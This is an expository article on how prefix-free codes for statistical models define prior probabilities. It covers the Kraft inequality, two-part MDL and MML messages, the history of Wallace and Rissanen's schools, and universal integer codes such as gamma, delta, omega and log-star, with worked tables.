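# Description-length priors: how a prefix-free code for models becomes a prior distribution

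## What do codes have to do with prior probabilities?

A description-length prior assigns probabilities to statistical models before any data are seen. It starts with a code that gives each model its own string of 0s and 1s. A model whose string has L bits gets a weight proportional to 2^-L, so each extra bit halves the weight. Statisticians and computer scientists use these priors to choose between models as different as decision trees and regression equations, and one of the main mathematical theories of induction is based on the same idea.

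### The missing prior

A *model* here is one fully specified probability distribution for the data, such as "the coin tosses are independent and heads has probability 3/4". A *model class* is a family of models of the same form, such as all coins with some fixed chance of heads. (Usage varies. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* calls the single distribution a "point hypothesis" and keeps "model" for the family.) The *likelihood* of a model is the probability it gives to the observed data. If 20 tosses produce 15 heads in some particular order, that sequence has probability (1/2)^20 under the fair coin, about one in a million. Under the 3/4 coin it has probability (3/4)^15 × (1/4)^5, which is 13.7 times as much.

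That ratio doesn't yet tell anyone what to believe, because most coins are near enough fair. The *prior* P(M) is the probability of model M before the data D, and the *posterior* P(M|D) is its probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(M|D) = P(M) × P(D|M) / P(D)

The term P(D) is the same for every model, so it cancels when we compare two models. Their *posterior odds*, the ratio of their posteriors, equal the ratio of their priors times the ratio of their likelihoods. If the fair coin's prior is four times that of the 3/4 coin, the posterior odds are 13.7/4, or about 3.4 to 1 in favour of the 3/4 coin.

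The "four times" in the coin example could in principle be estimated by testing a few thousand coins. Most models of scientific interest have no such population to sample, and the list of candidates is often infinite. In a Markov chain, for example, the probability of the next symbol depends on the previous k symbols, and the order k can be any whole number. The orders can't all have the same prior probability, because infinitely many equal weights add up to either zero or infinity, never to 1. The weights have to shrink somewhere along the list, so somebody has to decide which models come early, and codes offer a systematic way to do that.

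### Codewords without separators

A *bit* is one binary digit. A string of L bits can take 2^L forms, so picking out one of N equally probable items takes log N bits, where log is the base-2 logarithm throughout. For example, picking out one of eight such items takes three bits.

A code gives each item a *codeword*. Codewords can differ in length, and giving the short ones to common items saves bits, but the reader of a long message then has to work out where each codeword ends. If a = 0, b = 10 and c = 01, for example, the message 010 could mean "ab" or "ca". A comma between codewords would remove the ambiguity, but Grünwald points out that the alphabet would then have three symbols instead of two. Changing c to 11 removes the ambiguity and keeps the code binary. The code is now *prefix-free*, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader going from left to right knows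 at once when a codeword is complete. Requiring this property doesn't make codewords longer, because for any code whose strings of codewords can each be decoded in only one way, there is a prefix-free code with the same codeword lengths.

This rule limits the number of short codewords. Once a has the codeword 0, no other codeword can start with 0, which rules out half of all possible strings. A two-bit codeword rules out a quarter. This resembles dividing up a total probability of 1, and the Kraft inequality, proved in the next section, makes the resemblance exact.

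### A message in two parts

Now imagine a sender who has seen the 20 tosses and a receiver who hasn't. Before the tosses, they agreed on a list of models and a code for that list. In *An information measure for classification*, Wallace and Boulton (1968) call the whole set of such agreements the "code book".

The code has to be chosen before the tosses, because afterwards anybody can invent a code in which the observed sequence has the codeword 1 and claim to have compressed 20 bits into one. Grünwald uses a counting argument to show that there are so few short strings that, under any fixed code, fewer than one sequence in 2^k can shrink by more than k bits. The chance that a run of fair tosses shrinks by more than 20 bits is therefore below one in a million. So when a code chosen in advance does compress the data a great deal, the data very probably have some pattern that the code exploits.

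The sender transmits a *two-part code*. The first part is the codeword for a model M and takes L(M) bits. The second part is the data, written in a code designed for M, and takes L(D|M) bits. *Introduction to minimum message length inference* (Makalic and Schmidt, 2022) calls these parts the "assertion" and the "detail". A complex model has a long assertion and, if the model fits the data well, a short detail.

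If M gives the data probability P(D|M), the second part of the message can use a prefix-free code to encode them in -log P(D|M) bits, rounded up to a whole number. Rounding adds less than one bit to the entire message, so people usually ignore it and allow fractions of a bit. For example, encoding data with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. One of Grünwald's examples is a sequence of 10,000 binary symbols with about four times as many 0s as 1s. It takes 10,000 bits to write out directly, but about 7,200 with the code for a coin that shows 1 a fifth of the time.

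Grünwald argues that this is the only sensible choice for the second part, and he seems to be right. If the data come from M, no other code is shorter on average. With any other code lengths, one can construct two models for which choosing the shortest message gives the wrong one, however much data arrives.

Suppose the code book contains five coins and the data are again 15 heads in 20 tosses. The table lists the codewords and shows the whole procedure.

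| Chance of heads | Codeword | Bits for model | Prior | Bits for data | Total bits | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 20.00 | 21.00 | 0.18 |
| 3/4 | 100 | 3 | 1/8 | 16.23 | 19.23 | 0.62 |
| 7/8 | 101 | 3 | 1/8 | 17.89 | 20.89 | 0.20 |
| 1/4 | 110 | 3 | 1/8 | 32.08 | 35.08 | below 0.0001 |
| 1/8 | 111 | 3 | 1/8 | 45.96 | 48.96 | below 0.0001 |

The shortest message names the 3/4 coin, which also has the highest posterior. This is no accident. Put L(M) = -log P(M) and L(D|M) = -log P(D|M), and then

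L(M) + L(D|M) = -log [P(M) × P(D|M)] = -log P(M|D) - log P(D)

The last term doesn't depend on the model, so the model that minimises the left side maximises the posterior. The difference between two models' total lengths is the base-2 logarithm of their posterior odds. In the table, the total for the 3/4 coin is 1.77 bits shorter than the total for the fair coin, which gives odds of 2^1.77, or about 3.4, in its favour, the same as before.

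The prior matters more when there is less data. With 6 heads in 8 tosses, the total description takes 9.00 bits using the fair coin and 9.49 using the 3/4 coin, so the fair coin gives the shorter description. The codeword for the 3/4 coin is two bits longer, but using that coin saves only about 1.5 bits in encoding the eight tosses, compared with 3.8 bits for twenty tosses with the same proportion of heads.

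The identity works in both directions. A Bayesian with a prior can turn it into a code, and an engineer who writes down a code for models has thereby written down a prior, perhaps without ever having thought about probabilities. (Whether the engineer is then committed to *believing* that prior is a separate and contested matter. Grünwald says no.)

### Models with a dial

The five-coin table is artificial in one respect, because the chance of heads could be any number between 0 and 1. A finite message can't specify an arbitrary real number, so the code book can include only a selection of values, and someone has to decide how finely to space them.

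Makalic and Schmidt work this out for the number of heads in ten tosses, assuming that every probability of heads is equally likely beforehand. If the code book contains only the value 0.5, the first part of the message has zero length and the whole message averages 5.01 bits. The best code book contains four values, 0, 0.25, 0.70 and 1, and reduces the average to 3.65 bits. A sender who sees anything from five to nine heads names the value 0.70. A code book with a separate value for each of the eleven possible counts gives a longer average message than the four-value book, because the extra precision lengthens the first part more than it shortens the second.

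The equivalence of shortest message and highest posterior holds for a countable list of models, each with a definite weight. It does not extend to the peak of a posterior density over a continuous parameter. In his talk *A Brief History of MML*, Wallace (2003) stressed that "You can't equate posterior probability density with posterior probability". The peak of a density can shift when someone re-expresses the parameter, for instance by using the square of the chance of heads. Re-expressing the parameter does not change the probability of an entry in a code book, but that probability does depend on how coarsely the code book divides up the range.

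### Where the idea came from

Ray Solomonoff was the first to tie prior probability to code length. One proposal in his *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964) gives each sequence of symbols a prior probability that depends on how long an input must be to make a universal Turing machine (an idealised general-purpose computer) print it. His aim was more to predict how a sequence continues than to pick out one model of it.

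Chris Wallace and David Boulton didn't know of this work. They wanted a program that could sort objects into classes without being told how many classes there were. Wallace recalls that they spent weeks shouting at each other about it. Boulton, an engineer, saw a good classification as a way to compress the data, while Wallace wanted a proper Bayesian analysis. They did the mathematics separately and got the same answer.

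Wallace's half of the idea went back to a physics seminar. A group had found that cosmic rays seemed to peak at a certain time of the sidereal day, a result that chance alone would produce about once in a hundred tries. But they had chosen a window of about two hours to fit the peak, and would have been just as excited by a peak in any of the other eleven windows, so the odds of a fluke were more like one in eight. The effect disappeared over the following year. In a code, naming one of the twelve windows takes log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, which must be added to the description length of the hypothesis.

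The 1968 paper founded the *minimum message length* (MML) school. In its method, a message describes the classes first and then each object as a member of its class. Adding classes always shortens the description of the objects, but each class must also be described, which limits how many the program adds. Wallace and Boulton tried the program on about 30 measurements of 217 seal skulls from six species, without giving it the animals' sex. It found seven classes, which corresponded fairly closely to the male and female groups of the species that had enough skulls in the sample. It failed to separate two species whose skulls people also find hard to tell apart.

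They also anticipated the obvious objection that the form of a prior is "unknowable". They replied that they had assumed only a flat prior over the observed range of each measurement, and that what mattered was the precision with which the message states each value. This is a decent answer for the average length of a skull, but it is less convincing for the number of classes. They treated every number of classes from 1 to "say" 100 as equally likely and then ignored the constant length this adds to the message, which works only because they chose an upper limit.

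Jorma Rissanen founded the second school, *minimum description length* or MDL, ten years later. Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, showed that minimising the number of digits needed to write down a time series with the help of a model yields both the model's structure and its parameter values. According to Grünwald and Roos (2020), in *Minimum description length revisited*, this paper introduced the name MDL and the two-part code for parametric models. Rissanen had come across Wallace's work before publishing but, in Grünwald's account, developed the idea mostly independently. The MDL school later moved on to codes that don't specify a particular model, though the two-part code is still used in practice.

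None of this supplies the code for the models. Grünwald says that there is a principled choice for L(D|M), but that the simple two-part method comes with no clear guidelines for L(M). This choice can decide which model wins. Swapping the codewords of the fair coin and the 3/4 coin in the table reverses the result for the eight tosses, with the 3/4 coin now at 7.49 bits and the fair coin at 11. After twenty tosses the 3/4 coin wins under either code, but the swap raises its odds against the fair coin from 3.4:1 to 55:1.

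## Why does every prefix-free code define a prior?

A model with an L-bit codeword gets the weight 2^-L. These weights define a prior only if their total is finite, which isn't obvious when there are infinitely many models. The *Kraft inequality*, from Leon Kraft's 1949 MIT thesis, states that the sum of 2^-L over all codewords in any prefix-free code is at most 1, so the total is always finite. Conversely, for any list of whole-number lengths whose weights 2^-L add up to at most 1, there is a prefix-free code with exactly those lengths.

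### Shares of a tree

All binary strings can be arranged in a tree with the empty string at the root. Each string has two branches below it, one for adding a 0 and one for adding a 1, so a string of L bits is L levels down. That level has 2^L strings, which divide the tree below that level equally, so each has a 2^-L share.

In a prefix-free code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so no codeword sits below another and their shares don't overlap. If the longest codeword has m bits, a codeword of L bits has 2^(m-L) of the 2^m nodes on level m in its share. No node belongs to two codewords, so these numbers add up to at most 2^m, and dividing by 2^m gives the inequality. An infinite code may have no longest codeword, but the argument applies to every finite set of its codewords. Every finite part of the sum is therefore at most 1, so the whole sum is too.

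In the code 0, 10, 110, 111, the first codeword uses up the left half of the tree, the second uses half of what remains, and the last two split the final quarter. Their weights, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, add up to exactly 1, so the code is *complete*.

Conversely, any lengths whose weights total at most 1 can be turned into a prefix-free code. We sort the lengths from short to long and give each in turn the leftmost free node on its level. The lengths 1, 2, 3, 3 produce the code above. The codewords chosen so far always fill a solid block at the left edge of the tree. None of them is longer than the next one, so the block ends at a boundary between two nodes on the next codeword's level. The free space therefore consists of whole nodes on that level, and at least one is left because the weights, including the new one, total at most 1.

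Sorting requires knowing all the lengths in advance. Chaitin's *A Theory of Program Size Formally Identical to Information Theory* (1975) gives a proof, due to N. J. Pippenger, that the lengths can arrive in any order. Each codeword still takes the leftmost free node at its length, so the lengths 3, 1, 2, 3 produce 000, 1, 01 and 001. After each step, the free space consists of pieces whose sizes are different powers of 1/2. If every piece were smaller than the share 2^-L that the next codeword needs, all the pieces together would be smaller than 2^-L too. The next codeword can therefore fail to fit only if its share would push the total used above 1. A statistician can thus add codewords for new models later without changing the old ones, provided some of the tree is still free.

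The Kraft inequality constrains only the lengths of the codewords, so a code can satisfy it without being prefix-free. For example, the code 0, 10, 01 is ambiguous, but its weights sum to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. Satisfying the inequality implies only that some prefix-free code has the same lengths, such as 0, 10, 11.

Brockway McMillan proved in 1956 that the weights, 2^-length for each codeword, also sum to at most 1 in every code whose messages can be decoded in only one way. A short proof raises the sum of the weights, S, to the power n. Multiplying out gives one term, 2^-t, for each sequence of n codewords with t bits in total. Different sequences give different strings, because each message can be decoded in only one way. There are only 2^t strings of t bits, so the terms for each t add up to at most 1. If the longest codeword has m bits, t takes at most nm values, so S^n is at most nm.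 S must therefore be at most 1, since otherwise S^n would grow exponentially with n and eventually exceed nm.

### When some strings go unused

The code 00, 01, 10 is prefix-free, but no codeword starts with 11. Its three codewords have weight 1/4 each, for a total of 3/4, so the code is *incomplete*. Grünwald calls such a set of weights a "defective" distribution and suggests assigning the missing probability to an imagined outcome that never appears.

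*Normalising* means dividing every weight by the total, which here turns each 1/4 into 1/3. This multiplies every weight by the same factor, 4/3, which cancels in the ratio of any two posteriors, so normalising is unnecessary for comparing models.

We can also use the free quarter by shortening 10 to 1, which completes the code but doubles the third model's weight relative to the other two. Any incomplete code has room to shorten some codeword in this way. So a complete code has no unused space, but its weights aren't necessarily sensible.

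Waste in a code affects the prior when it falls on some models and not on others. Suppose the first bit of a codeword names one of two model classes, and two more bits name a model within the class. The first class has three models and leaves the string 11 unused, while the second has four models and uses all four strings. Every model then has a three-bit codeword and a weight of 1/8. After normalising, the classes have prior probabilities of 3/7 and 4/7, even though the first bit appears to treat them equally. To give the classes equal probability, the designer would have to make each codeword in the first class log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits, shorter. The difference is small here, but a very wasteful code for one class would act as a hidden penalty on every model in it.

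Incomplete codes occur in ordinary use. A decision tree classifies objects by asking a series of questions about their attributes, and some codes for trees include codewords for trees with more questions than there are attributes to ask about. *Decision Trees / Classification Trees*, a web page hosted at Monash University, describes the probability lost to these codewords as tiny and does not normalise. The loss is about 13% for a code that uses one bit at each node to say whether the tree branches there, if there are ten yes-or-no attributes and each path can use each one only once. That isn't tiny, but it lengthens every tree's codeword by the same 0.2 bits, so it doesn't affect comparisons between trees.

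### From a prior back to a code

A prior also defines a prefix-free code. Given a prior P, we can assign each model M a codeword length L(M) equal to -log₂ P(M), rounded up to a whole number. Rounding up makes 2^-L(M) no larger than P(M), so these weights add up to at most 1, and by the Kraft inequality a prefix-free code with these lengths exists.

Four models with prior probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 have ideal code lengths of 1.32, 1.74, 2.32 and 3.32 bits. Rounding up gives 2, 2, 3 and 4 bits, and one prefix-free code with these lengths is 00, 01, 100, 1010. Turning this code back into a prior doesn't recover the original one, because the first two models, which had odds of 4 to 3, now have equal weights. Since rounding up adds less than one bit to each length, it can change the odds between two models by almost a factor of two.

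Rounding errors can add up if the code describes a model in many pieces and rounds the length of each piece separately. Ten choices among three alternatives take 20 bits at two bits per choice. But there are only 3^10 = 59,049 possible combinations, so a single 16-bit codeword can specify all ten choices, and the ideal length is 15.85 bits. Quinlan and Rivest (1989), in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, justify fractions of a bit by pointing to arithmetic coding, which encodes a long series of choices together and comes close to the ideal total.

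Grünwald drops the codewords altogether. Nobody is going to send the message, so only the lengths matter. He redefines a code-length function as any assignment of non-negative lengths, not necessarily integers, for which the weights 2^-L add up to at most 1. Under this definition, the four models keep their ideal lengths, and converting the prior to lengths and back recovers it exactly.

### Why the weight is 2^-L

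The Kraft inequality shows that the weights 2^-L can serve as probabilities. There are also good reasons to prefer them to other weights that shrink with length.

Suppose someone picks a model by tossing a fair coin, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and stops as soon as the tosses spell a codeword. The chance of spelling a particular L-bit codeword is (1/2)^L, which is its weight. Because the code is prefix-free, stopping there never cuts off a longer codeword. If the code is incomplete, the tosses may reach a dead end such as 11, and the person then starts again from the first toss, which has the same effect as normalising. Chaitin describes a corresponding process for computer programs, in which a separate coin toss fills each square of the machine's program tape.

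The coin also explains why the probability is exponential in the codeword's length L. When a codeword consists of two independently chosen parts, their lengths add and their probabilities multiply, and an exponential function turns the sum into the product. The base is 2 because the code has two symbols; a code with three symbols would give 3^-L.

A second reason is that, as with data, the code with lengths -log P(M) has the shortest average codeword if models occur with frequencies P(M). With frequencies of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the code 0, 10, 110, 111 averages 1.75 bits, while the fixed-length code 00, 01, 10, 11 averages 2 bits. If the four models were equally frequent, the first code would average 2.25 bits and the fixed-length code would be shorter.

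To prove this in general, compare the lengths -log P with those of any other code, whose weights Q add up to at most 1. If all averages are taken with the probabilities P, the second code's average length exceeds the first's by the average of log(P/Q). The logarithm curve bends downwards, so the average of log(Q/P) is at most the logarithm of the average of Q/P. That average is the sum of the Qs, so its logarithm is at most zero. The average of log(P/Q) is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when Q equals P. The description-length prior is the only set of frequencies for which the chosen code would be the best possible.

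If the weights are 2^(-b × L(M)) for some b other than 1, the best model is the one that minimises b × L(M) + L(D|M), so each bit in the model's description counts as much as b bits in the data's. The table gives the normalised priors for the four-codeword example.

| Codeword | b = 1/2 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.369 | 0.500 | 0.727 |
| 10 | 0.261 | 0.250 | 0.182 |
| 110 | 0.185 | 0.125 | 0.045 |
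| 111 | 0.185 | 0.125 | 0.045 |

If b is at least 1, the weights 2^(-bL) are no larger than 2^-L, so their total is finite. If b is below 1, the total over an infinite list can be infinite. In one of Grünwald's codes for the whole numbers, the number k takes 2 log k + 1 bits, so the weights are proportional to 1/k^(2b) and their total is finite only if b is greater than 1/2. Shorter codes can require a larger b. If the length of k is log k plus a term that grows only like log log k, the total is infinite for every b below 1, and the weights cannot be normalised into a prior.

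### Probability spread over all strings

Quinlan and Rivest arrived at the weights for b = 2 by mistake. They wanted to show that choosing the decision tree with the shortest total message amounts to choosing the tree with the highest posterior, and for that they needed to turn code lengths into probabilities. Instead of considering only the codewords, they spread probability over *all* binary strings. A string of t bits received

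(1 - 1/r) × (1/(2r))^t

where r is a number greater than 1. There are 2^t strings of t bits, so together they get (1 - 1/r) × (1/r)^t, and these amounts add up to 1 over all lengths. The formula needs r above 1 because with weights of plain 2^-t each length would get a total of 1, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. For the "typical" value r = 2, the probability of a string is 1/2 × 4^-t.

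Assigning probability 2^-(2t+1) to each binary string of length t gives a valid distribution over all binary strings, but most strings aren't codewords. In the code 0, 10, 110, 111, the four codewords get a total probability of only 0.17. The empty string gets 1/2, and the rest goes to other strings that no sender would transmit. The sum of 2^-t over the codewords of a prefix-free code is already finite, so the extra factor of 2^-t is unnecessary.

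Wallace and Patrick (1993), in *Coding Decision Trees*, corrected the error by assigning a probability of 2^-t to a codeword of t bits. The error didn't affect which tree was chosen, because Quinlan and Rivest used the same formula for the d bits that describe the data with the help of the tree. This doubled both lengths, and the tree with the smallest t + d also has the smallest 2t + 2d.

The posterior odds, however, were badly wrong, because doubling the lengths squares the odds. If one tree's total message is five bits shorter than another's, the odds in its favour should be 32 to 1, but the faulty formula gives 1,024 to 1. Averaging the predictions of several trees with these weights would give the leading tree far too much influence. Normalising wouldn't have fixed the data part either. The sum of 4^-d over all possible data sets differs from tree to tree, so dividing by it could change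 the ranking.

Quinlan and Rivest also deliberately tried unequal weights. They minimised t + cd, which is equivalent to setting b = 1/c, on six data sets, training on two-thirds of each and testing on the rest. Going from c = 1 to c = 2 reduced the error rate from 17.9% to 11.5% on a data set called Endgame and from 20.5% to 13.5% on another, Prob-Disj, while three of the six hardly changed. The error rate on the Credit data also fell, from 17.4% to 13.5%, but at c = 8 that gain had almost disappeared. They admitted to having little theory for values of c other than 1. Elsewhere they suspected that their code for trees was inefficient on Endgame and Prob-Disj. If so, halving the weight on the tree's code length would partly make up for overlong codewords, but a better code would be the more natural fix.

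Solomonoff had met the same divergence decades earlier. Vitanyi's *Obituary* recounts that Solomonoff's original scheme used Turing machines with markers to show where the input ends. With a marker, any string could be an input, including one that begins with another complete input, so the sum of the resulting probabilities diverged. Chaitin's 1975 paper requires each program to indicate its own end, which makes the set of programs prefix-free.

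### Repairing a code that isn't prefix-free

Sometimes the only available description of a model is a compressed file or some other string whose end the reader couldn't detect. As long as different models have different strings, a simple repair works. First announce the length of the string, L, with a prefix-free code for whole numbers, and then send the string itself. The announcement takes 2 log L + 1 bits, so the total is

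L + 2 log L + 1

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) checks the Kraft inequality for a code that uses L + 2 log₂ L + 1 bits to encode a model described by an L-bit string. In the worst case, all 2^L strings of each length describe models, and their combined weight is 2^L × 2^-(L + 2 log₂ L + 1) = 1/(2L²). Summing over L = 1, 2, 3, ... gives π²/12, or about 0.82. This is less than 1, so the code is valid but incomplete. Multiplying the weights by 12/π² makes them sum to 1 in this worst case.

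Finzi and colleagues need such a prior to limit how much worse a large language model can do on new text than on its training text. For a model that large, announcing the length adds only about 61 bits to a description of a billion bits. For small models, it changes the prior substantially. A 10-bit string becomes 17.6 bits long and a 20-bit string 29.6, so the gap between them grows from 10 bits to 12 and the odds in favor of the shorter string increase by a factor of four. The announcement is unnecessary if all the strings have the same known length, as when a model has a fixed number of parameters with a fixed number of bits for each.

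### Several codewords for one model

So far each model has had one codeword, but many natural codes give a model more than one. Suppose a code describes an equation by listing its terms. An equation with five different terms can be written in 5! = 120 orders, so it has 120 codewords, all of the same length L.

A model with several codewords can be weighted in two ways. One is to add up the weights of all its codewords, because coin tosses that spell any of them select the model. The five-term equation then gets a weight of 120 × 2^-L, as if its codeword were 6.9 bits shorter. The other is to count only the shortest codeword, because a sender needs only one and will choose the shortest. The equation then gets a weight of 2^-L. Both sets of weights satisfy the Kraft inequality, since the second just leaves some codewords out.

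The choice between summing over a model's codewords and keeping only the shortest wouldn't affect the prior odds if every model had the same number of equally long codewords. But a two-term equation can be written in only two orders, while a five-term equation can be written in 120. Keeping only the shortest codeword therefore lowers the prior odds of the five-term equation relative to the two-term one by a factor of 60, or 5.9 bits. In codes like this one, the shortest-codeword rule adds a penalty for large models that the designer may not have intended.

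Giving an equation 120 codewords, one for each order of its terms, is wasteful because the sender needs only one. The sender and receiver could instead agree to list terms alphabetically and reassign the unused codewords, which would shorten each equation's codeword by the logarithm of its number of orders. Each equation would then get the same weight as it does from adding up the weights of its duplicate codewords in the original code, so adding up looks like the better rule wherever it is feasible.

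Summing over duplicate descriptions isn't always feasible, because the duplicates have to be recognised first. Reordered terms are easy to spot, but no general procedure can decide whether two computer programs always behave alike. Chaitin proved that, for the programs that make a universal computer print a given string, summing over all of them gives the same answer as using only the shortest, to within a constant number of bits. Ordinary codes have no such guarantee, and in the equation example the gap grows without limit as terms are added.

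Prediction can avoid the problem by averaging over all codewords, which doesn't require anyone to identify duplicates. Each codeword's prediction is weighted by its posterior probability, so the weights of codewords for the same model add up automatically. Valpola (2000) notes that probability theory calls for this average over every program, whereas work in the coding tradition often keeps only the shortest.

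## How can the whole numbers be coded, and what prior does each code imply?

Once every model has a single place on a list, the codeword for its position can serve as the codeword for the model, so a prior on the whole numbers is also a prior on the models. Allison, Konagurthu and Schmidt (2021), in *On Universal Codes for Integers*, suggest this when nobody knows the true probabilities but somebody can plausibly rank the hypotheses from most to least probable. Many models also contain a whole number, such as the order of a Markov chain or the number of classes, and a code for such a model usually begins with that number.

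An infinite list can't have equal weights, so the weights have to fall, and the Kraft inequality limits how slowly. Suppose the codewords never get shorter as k increases. The first k codewords then have at most L(k) bits each, so each has a weight of at least 2^-L(k). These weights add up to at most 1, so k × 2^-L(k) is at most 1, and L(k) is at least log k.

No code meets this bound for every k. Merhav (2026) points out in *Statistical Physics of Coding for the Integers* that the weights would have to be 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which have an infinite sum. Every code for the whole numbers therefore uses somewhat more than log k bits for some of them, and codes differ in which numbers get the extra bits.

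### From unary to omega

The *unary* code writes k as k - 1 zeros followed by a one, so 4 is 0001. The number k takes k bits, so its prior weight is 2^-k. Under this prior, 1 is 2^999 times as probable as 1,000.

Ordinary binary notation is much shorter. It needs floor(log k) + 1 digits, where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number, but a reader can't tell where the digits stop. Elias (1975), in *Universal codeword sets and representations of the integers*, constructed prefix-free codes that get round this. His *gamma* code first announces the number of digits in unary, and then gives the digits themselves without the first one, which is always 1. The number 10 is 1010 in binary. It has four digits, so its gamma codeword is 0001 followed by 010. The length is

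2 floor(log k) + 1

The number 1 gets a weight of 1/2, the numbers 2 and 3 get 1/8 each, and 4 to 7 get 1/32 each. The weight of k lies between 1/(2k²) and 2/k².

For large numbers, the unary announcement is the wasteful part. The *delta* code makes the announcement in gamma instead. The number 1,000 has ten binary digits, and announcing "ten" takes ten bits in unary but seven in gamma, so the whole codeword shrinks from 19 bits to 16. For 10, the change costs a bit, because "four" takes four bits in unary and five in gamma. The length of a delta codeword is

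floor(log k) + 2 floor(log(floor(log k) + 1)) + 1

and the weights fall roughly like 1/(k (log k)²).

*Universal Codes of the Natural Numbers* (Filmus, 2013) shows that this improvement wastes no probability. There are 2^(n-1) numbers with n binary digits, and each adds n - 1 bits to the announcement "n", so together they have exactly the weight of that announcement. If the code for announcements is complete, so is the new code.

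The *omega* code announces the length of the announcement as well, and keeps going until the length is trivial. For 10, the pieces are 1010, then 3 (the number of digits minus one), which is 11 in binary, and then 1 (the number of digits in 11, minus one). The sender transmits them in reverse order. Since every piece would start with a 1, that position is free to act as a flag: 0 means that the piece is a length, and 1 means that it is the number itself. The codeword for 10 is therefore 0, 01, 1010, which is seven bits. The length follows the rule

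L(k) = 1 + floor(log k) + L(floor(log k)), with L(1) = 1

### Rissanen's log-star prior

Omega's lengths come from a procedure. Rissanen (1983), in *A Universal Prior for Integers and Estimation by Minimum Description Length*, replaced them with a smooth formula, known as *log-star*:

log k + log log k + log log log k + ... + log 2.865

The sum includes only the positive terms. The constant 2.865 makes the weights add up to 1 and adds about 1.52 bits to every length. Rissanen wanted one prior for both the number of parameters in a model and their values. A real-valued parameter becomes a whole number when divided by its precision, so 3.1 stated to the nearest 0.1 becomes 31. The log-star prior then assigns a length to 31, and Rissanen chooses the precision that makes the total message shortest.

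The table gives the lengths in bits.

| k | Unary | Gamma | Delta | Omega | Log-star |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.52 |
| 10 | 10 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7.36 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19 | 16 | 17 | 17.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 39 | 28 | 31 | 29.06 |

Each bit of difference in code length doubles the odds, so the codes other than unary imply different priors even though they look similar. The prior odds of 10 against 1,000 are 4,096 to 1 under gamma, 1,024 to 1 under omega, about 994 to 1 under log-star and 256 to 1 under delta. Switching from gamma to delta therefore makes the larger number 16 times as probable relative to the smaller. Between 1 and 10, however, delta favors the smaller number more than the other three codes do, with odds of 128 to 1, against 64 to 1 for gamma and omega and about 58 to 1 for log-star.

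Neighbouring numbers can also get very different weights. Omega uses 7 bits for 15 and 11 bits for 16, because 16 needs another digit and another announcement. A Markov chain of order 15 would then be 16 times as probable beforehand as one of order 16, and it's hard to think of a reason for that. Under log-star the same step adds only 0.15 bits. The log-star curve still has kinks at 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, where a new term enters the sum. *Integer Distributions*, a web page on such codes, warns that these kinks can disrupt some optimisation algorithms.

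These codes start at 1, so for a quantity k that can be zero, such as the order of a Markov chain, people usually encode k + 1.

### What "universal" means

Elias called his codes *universal*. The definition uses the *entropy* H(P) of a distribution P, which is the average of -log P(k) and, apart from rounding, the shortest average length that any code can achieve when the numbers occur with frequencies P. In the version used by Yan, Han and Zheng (2026), in *Optimal Universal Coding of Integers*, a code is universal if there is a constant K such that

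average length ≤ K × max(1, H(P))

for every P with finite entropy under which no number is more probable than a smaller one. The 1 is there because even an almost certain outcome takes at least one bit to send.

Gamma satisfies this with K = 3. If the probabilities never increase, the first k numbers each have probability at least P(k), so k × P(k) is at most 1 and log k is at most -log P(k). The average of log k is therefore at most H(P). Gamma uses at most 2 log k + 1 bits, so its average is at most 2H(P) + 1, which is at most three times the larger of 1 and H(P).

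The unary code isn't universal. If the frequency of each whole number k is proportional to 1/k², the entropy is 2.36 bits and the gamma code averages 2.45 bits, but the unary code's average length is infinite.

Yan and Han (2025) list the smallest possible K for several codes in *The Construction of Near-Optimal Universal Coding of Integers*. It is exactly 3 for gamma, between 2.5 and 2.75 for delta, and between 2.1 and 3 for omega. As the entropy grows, the ratio of average code length to entropy approaches 1 for delta and omega, but can stay near 2 for gamma.

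No code can have a K below 2. Suppose the number 1 has probability 0.999 and the next 2^1000 numbers share the remaining 0.001 equally. The best code for this distribution gives 1 a single bit. That uses half the code tree, so the other numbers need 1,001 bits each and the average length is 0.999 + 1.001 = 2 bits. The entropy is only 1.011 bits, and more extreme versions of the example bring the ratio of average length to entropy arbitrarily close to 2. Yan and Han got within 2% of this limit with a code whose K is at most 2.0386. Yan and colleagues then found the exact optimum, 2.000124757..., and proved that distributions of this shape, with one highly probable number and a flat tail, are the worst case for every code.

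A universal code is safe for someone who knows which numbers are more probable but not how probable they are. However, its guarantee is about average code length and constrains the prior odds very little. Gamma and delta are both universal, but the odds of 1 against a million are 2^38 to 1 under gamma and 2^27 to 1 under delta, a difference of a factor of 2,048. Rissanen's term "universal prior" therefore shouldn't be taken to mean a prior that everyone ought to accept.

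### Why no prior falls most slowly

Delta's weights eventually exceed gamma's, and omega's eventually exceed delta's. But no code is best for all large numbers, because for every prior on the whole numbers there is another that falls more slowly.

Let w(k) be the weights of a prior that gives every number some probability, and let T(k) be the total weight of k and all later numbers. Define new weights

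v(k) = √T(k) - √T(k+1)

When these are added up, everything cancels except √T(1), which is 1, so they also form a prior. The old weight w(k) equals T(k) - T(k+1), which is v(k) multiplied by √T(k) + √T(k+1). The ratio of new weight to old is therefore

v(k) / w(k) = 1 / (√T(k) + √T(k+1))

As k increases, T(k) shrinks towards zero, so this ratio grows without limit, and so does the number of bits the new code saves.

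The prior 1/(k(k+1)) is a simple example. Its tail T(k) is 1/k, so the new weights are 1/√k - 1/√(k+1), which fall roughly like 1/(2k^1.5). The length for 1,000 drops from 19.9 bits to 15.9, while the length for 1 rises from 1 bit to 1.77. The lengths for 2 and 3 also rise, but from 4 onwards the new code is always shorter. Some lengths must rise if others fall, because both priors add up to 1.

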